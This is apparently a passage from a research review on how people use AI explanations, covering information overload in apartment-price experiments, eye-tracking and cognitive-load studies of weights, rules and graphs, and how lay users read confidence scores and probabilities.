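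The warning is the best evidence for overload. If people missed the layout because too much else was on the screen, pointing it out should help, and help most where the screen was fullest, which is roughly what happened. The weights were still on the screen when people saw the warning, so seeing them does not by itself stop people from correcting a price.

But besides directing attention, a red warning implies that the model may be wrong about this apartment and that people should do something about it. Even someone who had noticed all three bathrooms and still trusted the model would probably lower her estimate after seeing the warning. The warning also lowered the estimates of black-box users, who had no weights to distract them. Printing the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms in larger type, without comment, would better isolate the effect of attention.

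The overload account does not easily explain the order of the groups. The clear-8 display held the most information, yet clear-2 users stayed closest to the wrong price in both experiments. The account could still hold if clear-8 users also overlooked the layout but distrusted their model more, perhaps because of its odd negative weight for additional rooms. They did stray further from its predictions on ordinary apartments. In that case, though, their lower estimates had nothing to do with noticing the mistake, and the same might be true of other groups.

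The researchers used only the two-feature model in Experiment 4 because the number of features had not seemed to affect correction much. The results in their appendix are more mixed. For the three-bathroom apartment, the two-feature and eight-feature groups did not differ reliably in Experiment 1, differed slightly in Experiment 2, and differed clearly in Experiment 3. Without the eight-feature model, Experiment 4 also could not test whether more information does more harm, which is the most important question about overload.

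"Overload" also seems too strong a word for the effect of the clear-2 display. Its users saw only three numbers that black-box users did not: the two weights and the 260,000 dollars to subtract. Anyone who used the formula had to read the number of bathrooms, but the extra numbers could plausibly have distracted them from the number of bedrooms, which the formula leaves out.

A pilot study for Experiment 3 points to another explanation. Participants in the pilot priced each apartment before seeing the model and its prediction, then revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. The clear-2 group's first estimates were already closer to the model's predictions than other participants' were. In a footnote to the 2019 version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this group had learned the model's weights and started using them to price apartments. They mention this as a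 possible benefit of simple, clear models and as a problem for their design, which they then changed, but they do not connect it with the missed mistakes.

Learning the model's weights could well explain why people missed its large mistakes. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth 350,000 dollars will not find 1.5 million strange for an apartment with three. She may have noticed the unusual layout and thought it a selling point. This would explain why clear-2 users, whose weights were the easiest to learn, corrected the model least, and why some people went above its price. It would also explain why the effect persisted without the guessing step, and why a warning to think about the layout worked. Experiment 3 fits less well, because its participants also saw the weights with ten ordinary apartments before reaching the unusual ones. But they could also see their own earlier estimates,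 which may have protected them.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by hiding the weights just before an unusual apartment appears. If people missed the model's mistakes because of clutter, they should then do as well as the black-box group. They should still accept the model's price if the cause was having learned the weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are cautious about the overload explanation, writing in the abstract of the published paper that the effect was "seemingly due to information overload". In the first version, from 2018, they reported only that clear models did not improve people's ability to correct mistakes. They added the stronger finding, that clear models made correction worse, and the overload explanation in later versions. For Experiment 4, they had registered neutral hypotheses that the clear and black-box groups would differ both with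 and without the warning. The overload account implies a difference only without the warning, which fits the results better than the registered hypotheses do.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how participants reached their estimates, so they cannot say what people looked at, or whether those who lowered a price understood why it was too high. The sessions were also short, and each participant took part only once. The researchers recommend interviewing people or asking them to think aloud as they work, and following users for longer.

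All the large mistakes in these experiments also came from the same flaw, which was that the model overvalued bathrooms added to a small apartment. The mistakes occurred on three unusual apartments, two of them invented, each with too many bathrooms for its single bedroom. The researchers, who had built the model and were looking for a weak spot, found the flaw by reading the model's weights. Participants saw the same weights but had no reason to look for flaws.

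### What eye tracking could add

In the apartment experiments, the researchers could have used an eye tracker, which records where on a screen a person looks and for how long. They could then have checked whether clear-model users spent less time looking at the number of bedrooms than black-box users did, and whether those who looked at it least also corrected the price least. Both would have to be true if the crowded display overloaded people. If people had looked at the number of bedrooms just as long and accepted the price anyway, learned weights or plain trust in the model would be more likely explanations.

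Asking people how hard they found the task would be easier, but it may miss the effect. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked people's eyes as they read short news articles written or edited with AI. Each participant first read four articles with no notice that AI had been used. For the next eight, one group saw a one-line notice that an AI tool had helped, while the other saw a paragraph explaining what the tool had done and assuring them that a journalist had checked the result.

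Readers who got the one-line notice rested their gaze on the page about 19 percent longer than readers who got the paragraph, and their eyes made about 18 percent more jumps. Both groups rated the mental work almost the same, at roughly 9 points out of 30, so someone relying on a questionnaire alone would have seen no sign that the notices made a difference. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were also nearly the same size in both groups.

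Readers showed less visual effort with the longer notice, which suggests that the amount of text is a poor guide to overload. Prajod and colleagues think the single line made readers wonder what the AI had done and search the article for signs of it. That is plausible, and some readers complained in interviews that the line was vague. But the researchers could not confirm it with eye tracking, because they measured gaze over the whole page and do not know which parts people were looking at.

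The study was also small, with usable gaze data from 30 people on a research campus, most of whom knew a lot about AI. The researchers excluded six others who said they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, although those six would have been the most interesting participants for research on overload.

A nurse-scheduling study comes closer to providing the evidence about attention that the apartment experiments lacked. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared where people looked on the screen when AI advice came with and without explanations. With explanations, a larger share of their attention went to the advice and a smaller share to the shift plan, although the time they spent on each area did not change reliably. We would expect this pattern if explanations distract people from the case. The researchers instead took it as a sign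 that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. The gaze data fit both interpretations, and the plan would need a planted error to show whether people who looked at it less also missed more.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, reports that explanations which readers could verify helped them check the image, so explanations do not always pull attention away from the evidence. Researchers also cannot assume that people read every explanation they are shown. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had expected participants to study every explanation with equal care, but found that attention depended on how surprising the explanation was.

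In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit received both safe and unsafe AI advice. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations and stopped them more often than safe ones, though they let some unsafe ones through. They paid no more visual attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so suspicion does not seem to have led them to check the explanations more closely.

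## How the number of features and the level of detail affect mental work

A person who has noticed every fact on the screen still has to process them, and some explanations require far more mental work than others.

To use a list of weights, a person multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds the result to a running total. The two-feature apartment model takes four steps (two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction), while the eight-feature model takes sixteen (eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions). Someone who gets each step right 97 percent of the time would complete all four steps correctly 89 percent of the time, but all sixteen only 61 percent of the time.

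A person applies a rule by comparing values rather than multiplying them. If the rule covers apartments above 850 square feet with at least two bathrooms, she checks the floor area and the bathrooms, then reads off the estimate. Designers often join rules into a decision tree, a flow chart in which each comparison leads to another or to a prediction. A tree with three levels can contain seven thresholds, but estimating the price of any one apartment takes only three comparisons. She has to remember her place in the chart but not a running total. However, the answer is usually less precise, such as a price range or a class.

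### Early attempts to count the work

In 2019 and 2020, several groups looked for a number that would predict how hard an explanation is to use. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that a computer performs when it runs a model on one case. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to work out the predictions of decision trees, weighted sums and small neural networks by hand. For the weighted sums, participants filled in a worksheet by multiplying across each line and then adding down the column. They then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly, without blank lines for a second calculation. The features were labelled only with letters, so participants could not draw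 on knowledge of the subject.

As the number of operations rose, people took longer and got fewer answers right. They could no longer do the task with the largest neural networks.

The operation count can differ a lot between cases even when the number of features stays the same. Slack and colleagues give the example of a decision tree with only two features, where one case takes five branches and 17 operations to reach its prediction and another takes ten branches and 32 operations.

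Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kind of complexity is hardest for people. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, again so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants saw the rules and some facts about an alien, and had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, check one the system had made, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference.

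In separate experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation (both the number of lines and the number of items each line recommended), how often the same condition appeared in different lines, and the number of new concepts. For apartments, a designer might introduce a new concept by defining "family-sized" as having three bedrooms or more than 1,200 square feet, and then write a rule for family-sized apartments near a school. The user has to work out whether the apartment is family-sized, remember the answer, and go back to the rule.

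These are the additional seconds that people took to answer correctly:

| Addition to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| one line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one recommended item per line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one repeat of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added by far the most time. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, whereas lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added about 10. Repeated conditions added so little time that the difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it came up than when they defined it once and gave it a name, which saves words but gives the reader one more place to look.

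Lage and colleagues' comparison between concepts and lines is not quite even. People needed every new concept to answer the questions, but they could skip lines that did not apply to the alien. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much of the added text people had to use.

None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, and they think this is why harder rules made participants slower instead of less accurate. In their pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. Participants also rated the slower explanations as harder to use, but faster work meant better hourly pay, which may have influenced the ratings.

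The researchers recruited 900 lay users through Mechanical Turk but analysed data from only 367, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. Many people evidently struggled with the rules or did not try very hard, and the times in the table do not include theirs.

### Measuring load from graphs

A single weight cannot describe every relationship between a feature and a prediction. An extra 100 square feet may add a lot to the price of a small apartment and little to that of a large one. Generalised additive models therefore use a curve for each feature instead of a weight. The user reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. These models are often more accurate than a plain weighted sum, but the user has to read a grid of graphs.

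Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to balance low cognitive load against accuracy. They estimated cognitive load by counting visual chunks. A curve that only rises is one chunk, and every peak or trough adds another. Their software smoothed some curves, replaced others with a single weight and dropped the least useful features, producing many versions of a model with different cognitive loads and accuracies.

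One study measured how long people take to read chunks of information by asking 305 lay participants to study and memorise displays with 4, 8 or 12 features of house prices. Participants generally took longer to read displays with more features. But the number and type of graphs, participants' age and how well they remembered the display together accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time. Participants also read a feature's weight faster as a bar in a shared chart than as a straight line on its own graph, so the same feature can take more or less work depending on how a designer draws it.

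The study is weaker evidence that bends in a curve slow people down. In the fitted equation, more chunks reduce reading time when the number of curved graphs is held fixed, which would mean that wigglier curves are quicker to read. The data probably could not separate the effect of chunks from the effect of curved graphs, because most of the curved graphs had about the same number of chunks. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) later examined how kinks in a curve affect the load people perceive.

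Simplifying the display to fewer chunks made predictions less accurate on some of the four data sets that Abdul and colleagues tested. On others, the simplified model was about as accurate as the full set of curves, and for house prices in Ames, Iowa, plain weights predicted slightly better than the curves. In a further experiment, 398 people used either plain weights, the full curves or a COGAM mixture. The researchers conclude that the mixture can reduce load without losing accuracy, or improve accuracy without adding load. They chose this version of the mixture because it did well on both measures in their simulations, so other versions may do worse.

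Almost four out of five people who started that experiment failed a chart-reading test and could not continue, so the results probably understate how hard such graphs are for lay users in general. A public website could not exclude most of its visitors in this way.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) note in *Incremental XAI* that dropping features also limits what an explanation can express about the model. They propose letting people build up their knowledge over several explanations instead.

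### Rules, weights and what people do with them

These early measures assume that people do all the work an explanation requires. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what people actually do and built a computer model of it, CoXAM.

The researchers trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They then explained each network with a simpler model that imitated it, either a list of weights or a decision tree. With the weights, a total above zero meant one class and below zero the other. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

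To begin with, 24 undergraduates thought aloud as they used the explanations. They had two tasks: guessing what the network would predict, and changing one feature so that the prediction would flip. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| guess | weights | multiplied and added roughly, ignoring small amounts |
| guess | weights | skipped the arithmetic and went by which features were high and which way each one pushed |
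| guess | rules | followed the tree from the top, one threshold at a time |
| flip | weights | worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by a feature's weight |
| flip | weights | moved an influential feature until a flip felt likely |
| flip | rules | pushed a feature across one of the tree's thresholds |
| flip | either | repeated a change from an earlier case |

The main experiment had 340 lay participants from Prolific, not counting another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Each person saw explanations in the form of weights, rules, or a random mixture of the two, for predictions about either wine or mushrooms. They guessed the network's prediction in 40 cases, learning the answer after each one, and then tried to change the prediction in 40 more. The explanation was on the screen in half the cases, and people had to rely on memory in the other half.

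People guessed the network's prediction correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine when the rules were on the screen. From memory, they were correct 63.9 percent of the time for both, compared with 50 percent by chance. People who had learned from weights did about as well without the explanation as with it.

A tree is hard to remember because each step depends on the one before. A person has to recall each feature in order, its threshold and which branch to take, and a mistake in any of these can lead to the wrong part of the tree. The same feature can also appear twice with different thresholds. One student compared a wine's value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. Forgetting matters less with weights, because someone who has forgotten every number may still remember that alcohol counts towards Type 2, and forgetting one feature doesn't affect how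 the others are used.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people internalise weights more easily. That is plausible for wine, where people who had learned from weights were right 72.3 percent of the time from memory. But for mushrooms, people who could see the weights were right only 65.6 percent of the time. If the weights were not helping much, removing them would do little harm. People could also learn from the network's answer, which they saw after every guess.

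### Why the better format depended on the data

For mushrooms, people guessed correctly 13 percentage points more often with rules on the screen than with weights. For wine, people working from memory did 8 points better with weights than with rules. When people tried to flip the prediction for wine, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. For mushrooms, they succeeded about equally often with either format.

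The researchers give two reasons for the better result with mushroom rules. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer end points than the wine tree. The mushroom data also had more nonlinear relationships, such as a feature that matters only above a certain size. A threshold captures this well, whereas a weight treats every increase alike.

But a worse fit between the weights and the network cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers chose the test cases so that weights and rules each agreed with the network 90 percent of the time. A likelier reason is that people did not use the weights exactly. A rough idea such as "more alcohol means Type 2" works if it holds across the whole range, as it mostly does for wine, but it can mislead when a feature's effect levels off or reverses.

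The size of the numbers may also have mattered. The wine features had larger values, which are harder to multiply and add in one's head. In the researchers' simulations, rough arithmetic gave the right answer for wine 48 percent of the time, while going by feel was right 73 percent of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 63 percent compared with 53 percent for going by feel.

### Trading accuracy against time

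CoXAM simulates a user who chooses the strategy that seems most worthwhile. It scores each strategy by this formula:

value = probability of a correct answer − cost per second × expected time

Suppose careful arithmetic is right 80 percent of the time and takes 30 seconds, while going by feel is right 70 percent of the time and takes 10 seconds. If each strategy's score is its accuracy minus 0.01 per second, arithmetic scores 0.50 and feel scores 0.60, so the simulated user goes by feel. If the penalty is only 0.002 per second, the scores are 0.74 and 0.68, so the user does the arithmetic. A shortcut can therefore be sensible for someone in a hurry, even though it causes more mistakes.

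The researchers assume that reading one item takes one second and each calculation takes two. At those rates, someone would need about 13 seconds for the two-feature apartment formula and 49 for the eight-feature one, and probably longer because of its awkward decimals. Participants in those experiments were paid the same however well they did, so the longer calculation may not have seemed worth the effort to many of them. That would fit the finding that seeing all eight weights did not help people simulate the model.

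CoXAM also takes account of how clear-cut a case is. If *w* is a feature's weight and *x* its value, the strength of the evidence is:

evidence = |sum of all *wx*| / sum of all |*wx*|

With contributions of +50, +40 and −10, the evidence is 80/100, or 0.8, and a rough look is enough to get the right answer. With +50, −45 and +5, the evidence is only 10/100, or 0.1, because the contributions nearly cancel. Both cases have three features, but the simulated user takes longer on the second and is more likely to get it wrong. One of the students also said it was hard to decide when the total was close to zero.

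When CoXAM guessed predictions, its average accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of people's across conditions. This close match is partly to be expected, because the researchers had adjusted the simulation to each participant's answers in the same 40 cases. They also inferred the 340 participants' strategies from the simulation rather than observing them, so the think-aloud sessions are the only direct evidence of how people reasoned.

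### When an explanation makes the work lighter

An explanation can make a task less demanding, even though it adds material to process. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) found this in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, a study of Bayesian optimisation, in which software searches for the best settings of a machine by trying some, learning from the results and suggesting others. Participants used an imaginary egg cooker with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, and had to adjust the suggested settings until the egg came out soft-boiled.

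The 213 participants came from Prolific and needed no expertise in tuning machines, although about half said they used AI often. Each cooked three eggs with only the software's suggested settings. They then cooked three more with an explanation of which settings to leave alone and what range to try for the others. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. They had up to five attempts at each egg.

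People succeeded with 29 percent of the eggs without an explanation and 54 percent with one. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Format | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| bar chart | 66.0 | 59.6 |
| rules | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| text | 64.3 | 56.8 |

The three formats did not differ reliably in success or demand. An overall workload score, which also includes physical effort and time pressure, fell only slightly, from 44.8 to 44.1.

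The explanations probably made the task easier by narrowing the search. Someone who knows that only the egg's mass and the proportion of yolk need adjusting can ignore the other settings. The weights in the apartment experiments didn't reduce the work in this way. Participants already saw the model's prediction before setting a price, so checking the sum was extra work.

Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone cooked the eggs without an explanation first. People who had just succeeded may also have remembered the task as easier. Chakraborty and colleagues raise a similar worry about participants' ratings of their own understanding. A fairer test would give half the participants the explanation first.

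Among specialists, a study of breast cancer diagnosis found little change in mental demand as explanations became more detailed. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose ultrasound images. After a round without AI, the clinicians went through four stages of ten images each:

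- the AI's suggested diagnosis alone
- the diagnosis with a probability for each possible answer
- the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
- markings that also distinguished areas of high and low confidence

On a five-point scale, mental demand was 0.04 to 0.18 points lower in the three later stages than with the diagnosis alone, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Stress was higher in all three later stages, but the increase was statistically significant only in the stage that introduced the tumour markings, where it was 0.39 points. Stress fell again in the last stage, which had the most detail.

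The stress result is weak evidence that detail overloads people. The researchers made six such comparisons, and at least one would look this strong by chance about 9 percent of the time. With 28 people, the study could also have missed changes smaller than about 0.3 points. The stages always came in the same order, so clinicians may have grown used to the task or tired of it as the detail increased.

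Like the 271 prospective physicians in Herm's (2023) *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, these clinicians were not lay users. Rezaeian and colleagues cite Herm's experiment, which used chest X-rays, as evidence that load depends on the type of explanation. A radiologist can check a marked tumour almost at a glance, but someone who has never read an ultrasound image would have to trust the marking or puzzle over it, so the ratings may not carry over to lay users.

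### What the number of features predicts

The number of features is a good guide to mental work when people need an exact answer and every feature affects it. For example, when people guess the price a model predicts for an apartment, leaving out a feature makes the guess wrong by that feature's whole contribution.

The length of an explanation matters much less when a rough answer is enough. In the wine and mushroom experiment, people saw either three or six weights, or a tree with two or three levels, and the length made no significant difference to their accuracy. With weights, they only had to decide whether the total was above or below zero, so they could often ignore the small contributions, a shortcut the tutorial suggested. However, the study could have missed a modest effect because it had fewer than 30 people on average for each combination of data, format and length.

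A designer could get a better estimate by counting the steps a typical user needs to answer a typical question, including looking up definitions, and subtracting the steps the explanation saves. This count would still not show whether the user will catch the model's mistakes. People who saw two weights had a quarter as much arithmetic to do as people who saw eight, yet their estimates stayed closer to the model's wrong price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

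## How lay users read probabilities and confidence scores

Lay users can easily see that a confidence score of 90 percent is higher than one of 60 percent. It is harder for them to know what the percentage refers to, especially when other percentages appear next to it.

### Three percentages on one screen

Suppose a page about a loan application shows 30 percent, 70 percent and 83 percent. The 30 percent is the predicted risk, the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Because this is below half, the model predicts that she will repay, with 70 percent confidence. The 83 percent is the model's accuracy, the share of a large set of other applications that it predicted correctly.

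The model's accuracy is the same on every page, so it can't help users decide which predictions to doubt. Risk and confidence change from case to case, and they can rise together. If the next applicant's risk of not repaying is 90 percent, the model predicts that he won't repay, with 90 percent confidence. A lay user who is used to high percentages being good news could easily misread his page.

### Calibration

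A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its predictions are correct. About 80 percent of the predictions it scores at 80 percent, for example, should be correct. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes, grouped into bands by score. A single case, such as whether one loan applicant repays, shows only whether that prediction was correct.

Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence in its predictions for 50 applications and gets 35 right, and reports 60 percent confidence for another 50 and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 70 percent in the first group, 20 points below its confidence, and 60 percent in the second, the same as its confidence. Researchers call the average gap between confidence and accuracy the expected calibration error, which is 10 points across these 100 cases.

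Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right on 80 of 100 cases and gives every case a score of 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find the 20 errors. If the model instead gives 96 percent to half the cases and 64 percent to the other half, and both scores are calibrated, the high-scoring half contains 2 errors and the low-scoring half 18. Someone with time to check 50 cases would come across 18 of the 20 errors by checking the low-scoring half, compared with about 10 by picking cases at random.

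### Counting a thousand people

Even a user who knows a model's error rates can badly misjudge how often its warnings are right. Imagine a tool that warns people they may have a certain medical condition. It warns 80 percent of those who have the condition and, by mistake, 10 percent of those who don't. A clinic uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
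|---|---|---|---|
| has the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The tool warns 170 of the 1,000 people, and 80 of those 170 have the condition, so a warning is right only 47 percent of the time. The tool's accuracy is still 89 percent, because it is right about 80 people with the condition and 810 without it. A tool that never warned anyone would be right 90 percent of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same error rates would produce 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about one warning in 13 would be right.

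The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people find this kind of problem easier with counts, known as natural frequencies, than with percentages. The counts 80 and 90 already reflect how many people have the condition, so the reader only has to add them and see what share 80 makes up. Someone who starts from the percentages has to multiply each rate by the share of people it applies to:

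(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.47

It is easy to leave out one of these multiplications and conclude that a warning is right 80 percent of the time.

Many people can't convert between percentages and counts. *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act* (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014) reviews research on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one survey of Americans it cites, 17 percent could not work out how many people in 1,000 would get a disease if the chance was 10 percent, and only 24 percent could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage.

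However, a count can make a risk seem greater than the equivalent percentage does. In *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (2008), the psychologist Ellen Peters describes a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged whether to discharge a mental patient. 41 percent refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, compared with 21 percent when they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. Follow-up work suggested that the count made people picture a violent patient, while the percentage brought up milder images. In other experiments, only less numerate people saw more risk in a count than in the equivalent percentage.

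People can also focus on a count and overlook the total. Peters and her colleagues offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other had 1 out of 10, so the second bowl gave a better chance of winning. A third of the less numerate participants chose the bowl with nine, compared with 5 percent of the more numerate. Readers may make the same mistake when a page gives one risk as 9 in 100 and another as 1 in 10, and the 2014 review recommends using the same total throughout.

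Replacing the numbers with words would probably make matters worse. According to the review, "common" means 50 percent to some people and 25 percent to others. People also tend to overestimate the risk of a drug's side effects when they read only a verbal label. Numbers reduced that error even among people who were bad with numbers.

### Fewer facts about hospitals

In three experiments on choosing a hospital, 303 working-age adults did better when they had less to read or when the important figures were easier to understand (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, 2007). The experiments didn't involve a model, but someone reading several percentages beside a prediction faces a similar problem.

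In the first experiment, one group saw only the most relevant facts about each hospital, such as the percentage of patients who received the recommended care. Another group also saw less relevant facts, such as the number of general-care beds. The first group understood the most relevant facts better and was more likely to choose a better hospital.

In the second experiment, people chose better hospitals when symbols like those in consumer magazines made only the more important quality measure easy to judge than when symbols did so for every measure. In the third, people did better with the number of nurses per 100 patients than with the number of patients per nurse, because they expect a higher number to be better. A page that shows a predicted risk next to an accuracy figure combines a number that is better when lower with one that is better when higher.

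Less numerate people benefited most. That fits the idea that irrelevant numbers do harm by using up effort, although such numbers may also mislead people who don't know which facts matter. Someone who has never compared hospitals could reasonably suppose that one with more beds is better.

Showing fewer facts helped much less in a Dutch experiment. In *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012) showed 414 people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that performed hip and knee operations. The number of facts slightly affected how well people understood the information, but not which hospital they chose or how easy they found the choice. Age and reading skill mattered more than the number of facts.

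The Dutch design may explain the difference. The researchers counted one hospital as best or tied for best on every aspect, so the added facts gave people little reason to change their minds. Most participants also read well, and 88 percent got every question right on a short literacy test. Additional facts probably do more harm when they favour a worse option, as the number of beds could, and when the reader struggles with numbers.

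Summaries are another way to give people less to take in, though they don't necessarily make people read less. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, built an assistant that summarised people's own notes as they uncovered facts about two options. Some people got a gist summary of the main differences between the options, and others got a verbatim summary that kept the details. In the main experiment, with 54 people, those with the assistant chose the better option more often than those without it, but they also uncovered about nine more facts per decision. The gist version led to more accurate choices than the verbatim one only when important and trivial facts came in random order. People felt more confident about their information with the gist version, even though their choices were no more accurate overall. The assistant made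 no predictions and gave no probabilities, so the study is only loosely relevant to confidence scores.

### Confidence scores in loan decisions

Research on confidence scores has often found that they change when people follow a model without improving their decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. They followed the model more often when its confidence was higher. This is the basic aim of trust calibration, which means matching one's trust in each prediction to how likely it is to be right. But the researchers found no evidence that the scores made people's final predictions more accurate. A person who doubts a prediction still needs outside knowledge to correct it.

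*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) studied confidence scores alongside explanations. The study recruited 288 people through Prolific, most of whom had little experience of loan decisions, and asked them to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven features. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision in the second set.

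The researchers divided participants into six groups. One group worked without the model. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy, which was 83 percent. The other four each saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar applicants, a bar chart of each feature's contribution, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The model's output appeared together with the application, so participants did not have to decide for themselves first.

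These averages for the second set of applications come from the researchers' case-by-case results:

| Model's prediction | Confidence | Cases | People who followed it | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | high | 2 | 88% | 3.2 |
| right | low | 3 | 57% | 3.8 |
| wrong | high | 2 | 79% | 3.4 |
| wrong | low | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

People followed the model 84 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 61 percent when it was low. They also rated the high-confidence cases about 0.4 points easier on the seven-point scale that Cau and Spano use to measure cognitive load.

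But people followed wrong predictions with high confidence more often than right predictions with low confidence. This is partly because the researchers had chosen cases with many errors, to see whether people would rely on the model too much. The model was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Its accuracy over all eight was 62.5 percent, below the 83 percent shown on the screen. Someone who always accepted its prediction would have got five applications right, whereas participants with a model averaged about 4.2.

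The scores were also misleading, because they looked like probabilities but weren't. Cau and Spano had converted a measure of the model's uncertainty to a scale from 0 to 100. The low scores ran from 9 to 43 percent, but when a model picks the likelier of two answers, that answer's probability should be at least 50 percent. A participant who took 9 percent to be the probability that the prediction was right should have chosen the other answer.

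The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the confidence scores. The high-confidence and low-confidence cases were different applications, and models tend to give their highest confidence scores to clear-cut applications, which people may also find easier to judge. No group saw the model's prediction without its confidence score. A better test would show different people the same application with different confidence scores.

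Contrary to Cau and Spano's expectation, the bar chart of contributions did not reliably make people more accurate than the other displays did. In direct comparisons, accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the six groups. The abstract's claim that counterfactuals improved accuracy rests on exploratory analyses. In the planned analysis, the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar chart.

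After each decision, people who had explanations ranked what had mattered most to them, and they put the applicant's details first. Overall, they ranked the explanation second and the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy last, whether or not they enjoyed hard thinking. But when Cau and Spano split the cases by confidence, the information about the model ranked above the explanation in high-confidence cases and level with it in low-confidence ones. These results are hard to reconcile, because everyone saw four cases of each kind. The rankings also show only what people believed had influenced them, and people who said the model mattered least still followed its high-confidence advice most of the time.

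### Scoring the explanation

A score can help a lot when it reflects evidence that the user can't see. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examines models that answer questions about images. Blind people use such models and can't check the answers against the picture. The model can give written reasons for its answer, but these can also persuade people of wrong answers.

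The researchers therefore scored the explanations in two ways. For visual fidelity, software turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a second model answers them by looking at it. The score is the share of details that the second model confirms. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

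In one example, a model answered that a photo showed noon, when the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time and described the shadows as showing the sun at its highest. A second model confirmed half the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98 divided by the sum of the three probabilities, 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low even though the explanation sounds convincing.

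He and colleagues then asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether a model's answers were right without seeing the images. Each version of the display had 30 participants and 300 judgments for each of two sets of questions. On the set that needed everyday knowledge, people who saw the product of the two scores were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the explanation. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. If the score had only made people more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers.

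The researchers also showed some people random scores, and the real scores led to more accurate judgments. The benefit therefore came from the information the scores gave about each answer, and not just from seeing a number. However, participants could answer "unsure", and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating accuracy, so part of the improvement could come from people declining to judge the harder cases.

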